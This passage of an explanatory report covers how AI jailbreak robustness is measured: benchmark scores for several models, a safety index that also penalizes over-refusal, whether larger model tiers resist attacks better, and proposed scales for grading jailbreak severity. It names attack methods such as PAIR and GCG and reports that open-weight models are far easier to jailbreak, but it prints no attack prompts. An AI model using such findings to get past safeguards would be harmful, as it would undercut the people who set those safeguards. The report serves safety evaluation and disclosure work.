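Older benchmarks can miss this weakness. Ubicloud, a cloud computing company, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with parts of JailbreakBench based on PAIR and GCG, and gave it 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 scored 100, and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 99.5. DeepSeek scored lowest, but its score suggests that it resists most jailbreaks, whereas FAR.AI's attacks almost always succeeded. The scores also cannot be used to distinguish the other three models, which are all at or near the maximum.

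DeepSeek may have trained the model on well-known prompts, but the two tests also used different requests and judges.

Weak safeguards are harder to fix in open-weight models because a developer cannot update copies that people have already downloaded. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. The open-weight models had no added filters, while the closed ones often did, so differences in safety training may not explain the whole gap.

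### Scores that include harmless requests

Artificial Analysis's *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced a Safety Index for 56 models. It combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests under common jailbreak techniques. The index averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals.

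An index can penalize over-refusal while still putting safety first. Consider a hypothetical index that averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with the first counted twice as much. A model that refused everything would score 67, instead of the 100 it would get if only refusals of harmful requests counted. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would score about 92.

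The drawback of using a single number is that a low score could mean that a model is vulnerable to jailbreaks, complies with plain harmful requests or refuses too many harmless ones. The adversarial evaluation on its own is more useful to readers interested mainly in jailbreaks. The index also covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, which avoids disputes about borderline requests but leaves out many cases where over-refusal is most likely.

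Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without external filters. This realistically reflects what an attacker would face, but it gives closed models an advantage that may be unrelated to their training.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses a different baseline in its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark. Version 0.5, from October 2025, measures a "resilience gap", which is the share of safe replies without an attack minus the share under attack.

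A model with a smaller gap can still be less safe. For example, if one model gives safe replies 98% of the time without an attack and 88% with one, while another goes from 70% to 66%, the second has the smaller gap, 4 points instead of 10, but is much less safe in both conditions. The gap measures how much the attacks reduce safe replies, so it is useful only alongside both rates.

### What these results can say about size

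Companies often sell several tiers of a model, and the cheaper tiers are usually smaller. When parameter counts are secret, comparing tiers from the same generation is the closest substitute for comparing sizes. In the table below, the later F5 ranking comes from an updated edition of the F5 Labs leaderboard.

| Test | Higher tier | Lower tier | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, chemical (lower is better) | GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% | GPT-6.2 Sol, 2.3% | Higher |
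| Gray Swan, biological (lower is better) | GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.9% | GPT-6.2 Sol, 3.3% | Higher |
| F5, June 2026 (higher is better) | GPT-5.5, 65.35 | GPT-5.4 Nano, 74.73 | Lower |
| F5, July 2026 (higher is better) | GPT-5.5, 78.47 | GPT-5.4 Nano, 76.08 | Higher |
| F5, later ranking (higher is better) | Claude Sonnet 5, 98.00 | Claude Haiku 5.5, 94.61 | Higher |

The higher-tier model did better in four of the five rows, but this is weak evidence that size helps. Only the Gray Swan rows compare models of the same generation. The two F5 rows for GPT models compare the same pair a month apart, and the result reversed.

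The Gray Swan differences are also small. If the true break rates were 2.9% and 3.3%, testers would need about 29,000 attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The chemical weapons results are further apart, so about 3,500 attempts per model would be enough.

A small model with good safeguards can be more robust than a large one. Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's lowest tier, scored 93.63 on F5's June list, while the much larger Qwen3.5 397B scored 77.58. The two models come from different developers, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

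Even a consistent gap between tiers could have causes other than size. Developers may train the tiers differently, let one reason longer before it answers, or put stricter filters around the model they consider more dangerous. A filter shared by both tiers could also hide a difference between the models themselves by blocking most attacks before they reach either one.

Timm and colleagues suggest that the strongest results on their leaderboard come from more than a year of work on layered defenses. That is plausible, but their test cannot measure each layer's effect separately. For open-weight families with several sizes, testers could run every model without filters, as Artificial Analysis does, and publish the jailbreak results for each size. Developers of closed models could run the same test internally, since they know the parameter counts and can switch off the filters.

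### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

In a success rate, a jailbreak that produces information from a textbook counts as much as one that helps an expert carry out an otherwise impossible attack. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, proposed a common scale for grading jailbreaks by severity.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal for grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how broadly they work and how easy they are to deploy. Ferreira compares the proposal to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws.

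Anthropic published a similar draft for cybersecurity in July 2026. Its scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grade depends on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Closest measure in the 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None |
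| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it helps with | FAR.AI's 75% requirement |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | None |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique | FAR.AI's search cost |

The scores for the four criteria add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if a jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique rarely worked. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is graded CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

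Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now be graded CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw, even though its success rate would be the same.

Suppose a jailbreak works 20% of the time on both a small model and a large one from the same family. If only the large model can find flaws that existing tools miss, the jailbreak is more severe on that model. A large model may therefore need a lower jailbreak success rate than a small one to be equally safe.

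Severity grades cannot replace success rates, because they describe individual jailbreaks rather than how often jailbreaks succeed. A model with one critical jailbreak might resist every other attack. Capability gain is also harder to measure than refusal. Timm and colleagues did not check replies for accuracy, so their results would not be enough to grade the jailbreaks they found.

Reviewers can also disagree about a grade, and a developer has an incentive to favor a low grade for its own model. Outside researchers could provide a check, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that these researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies.
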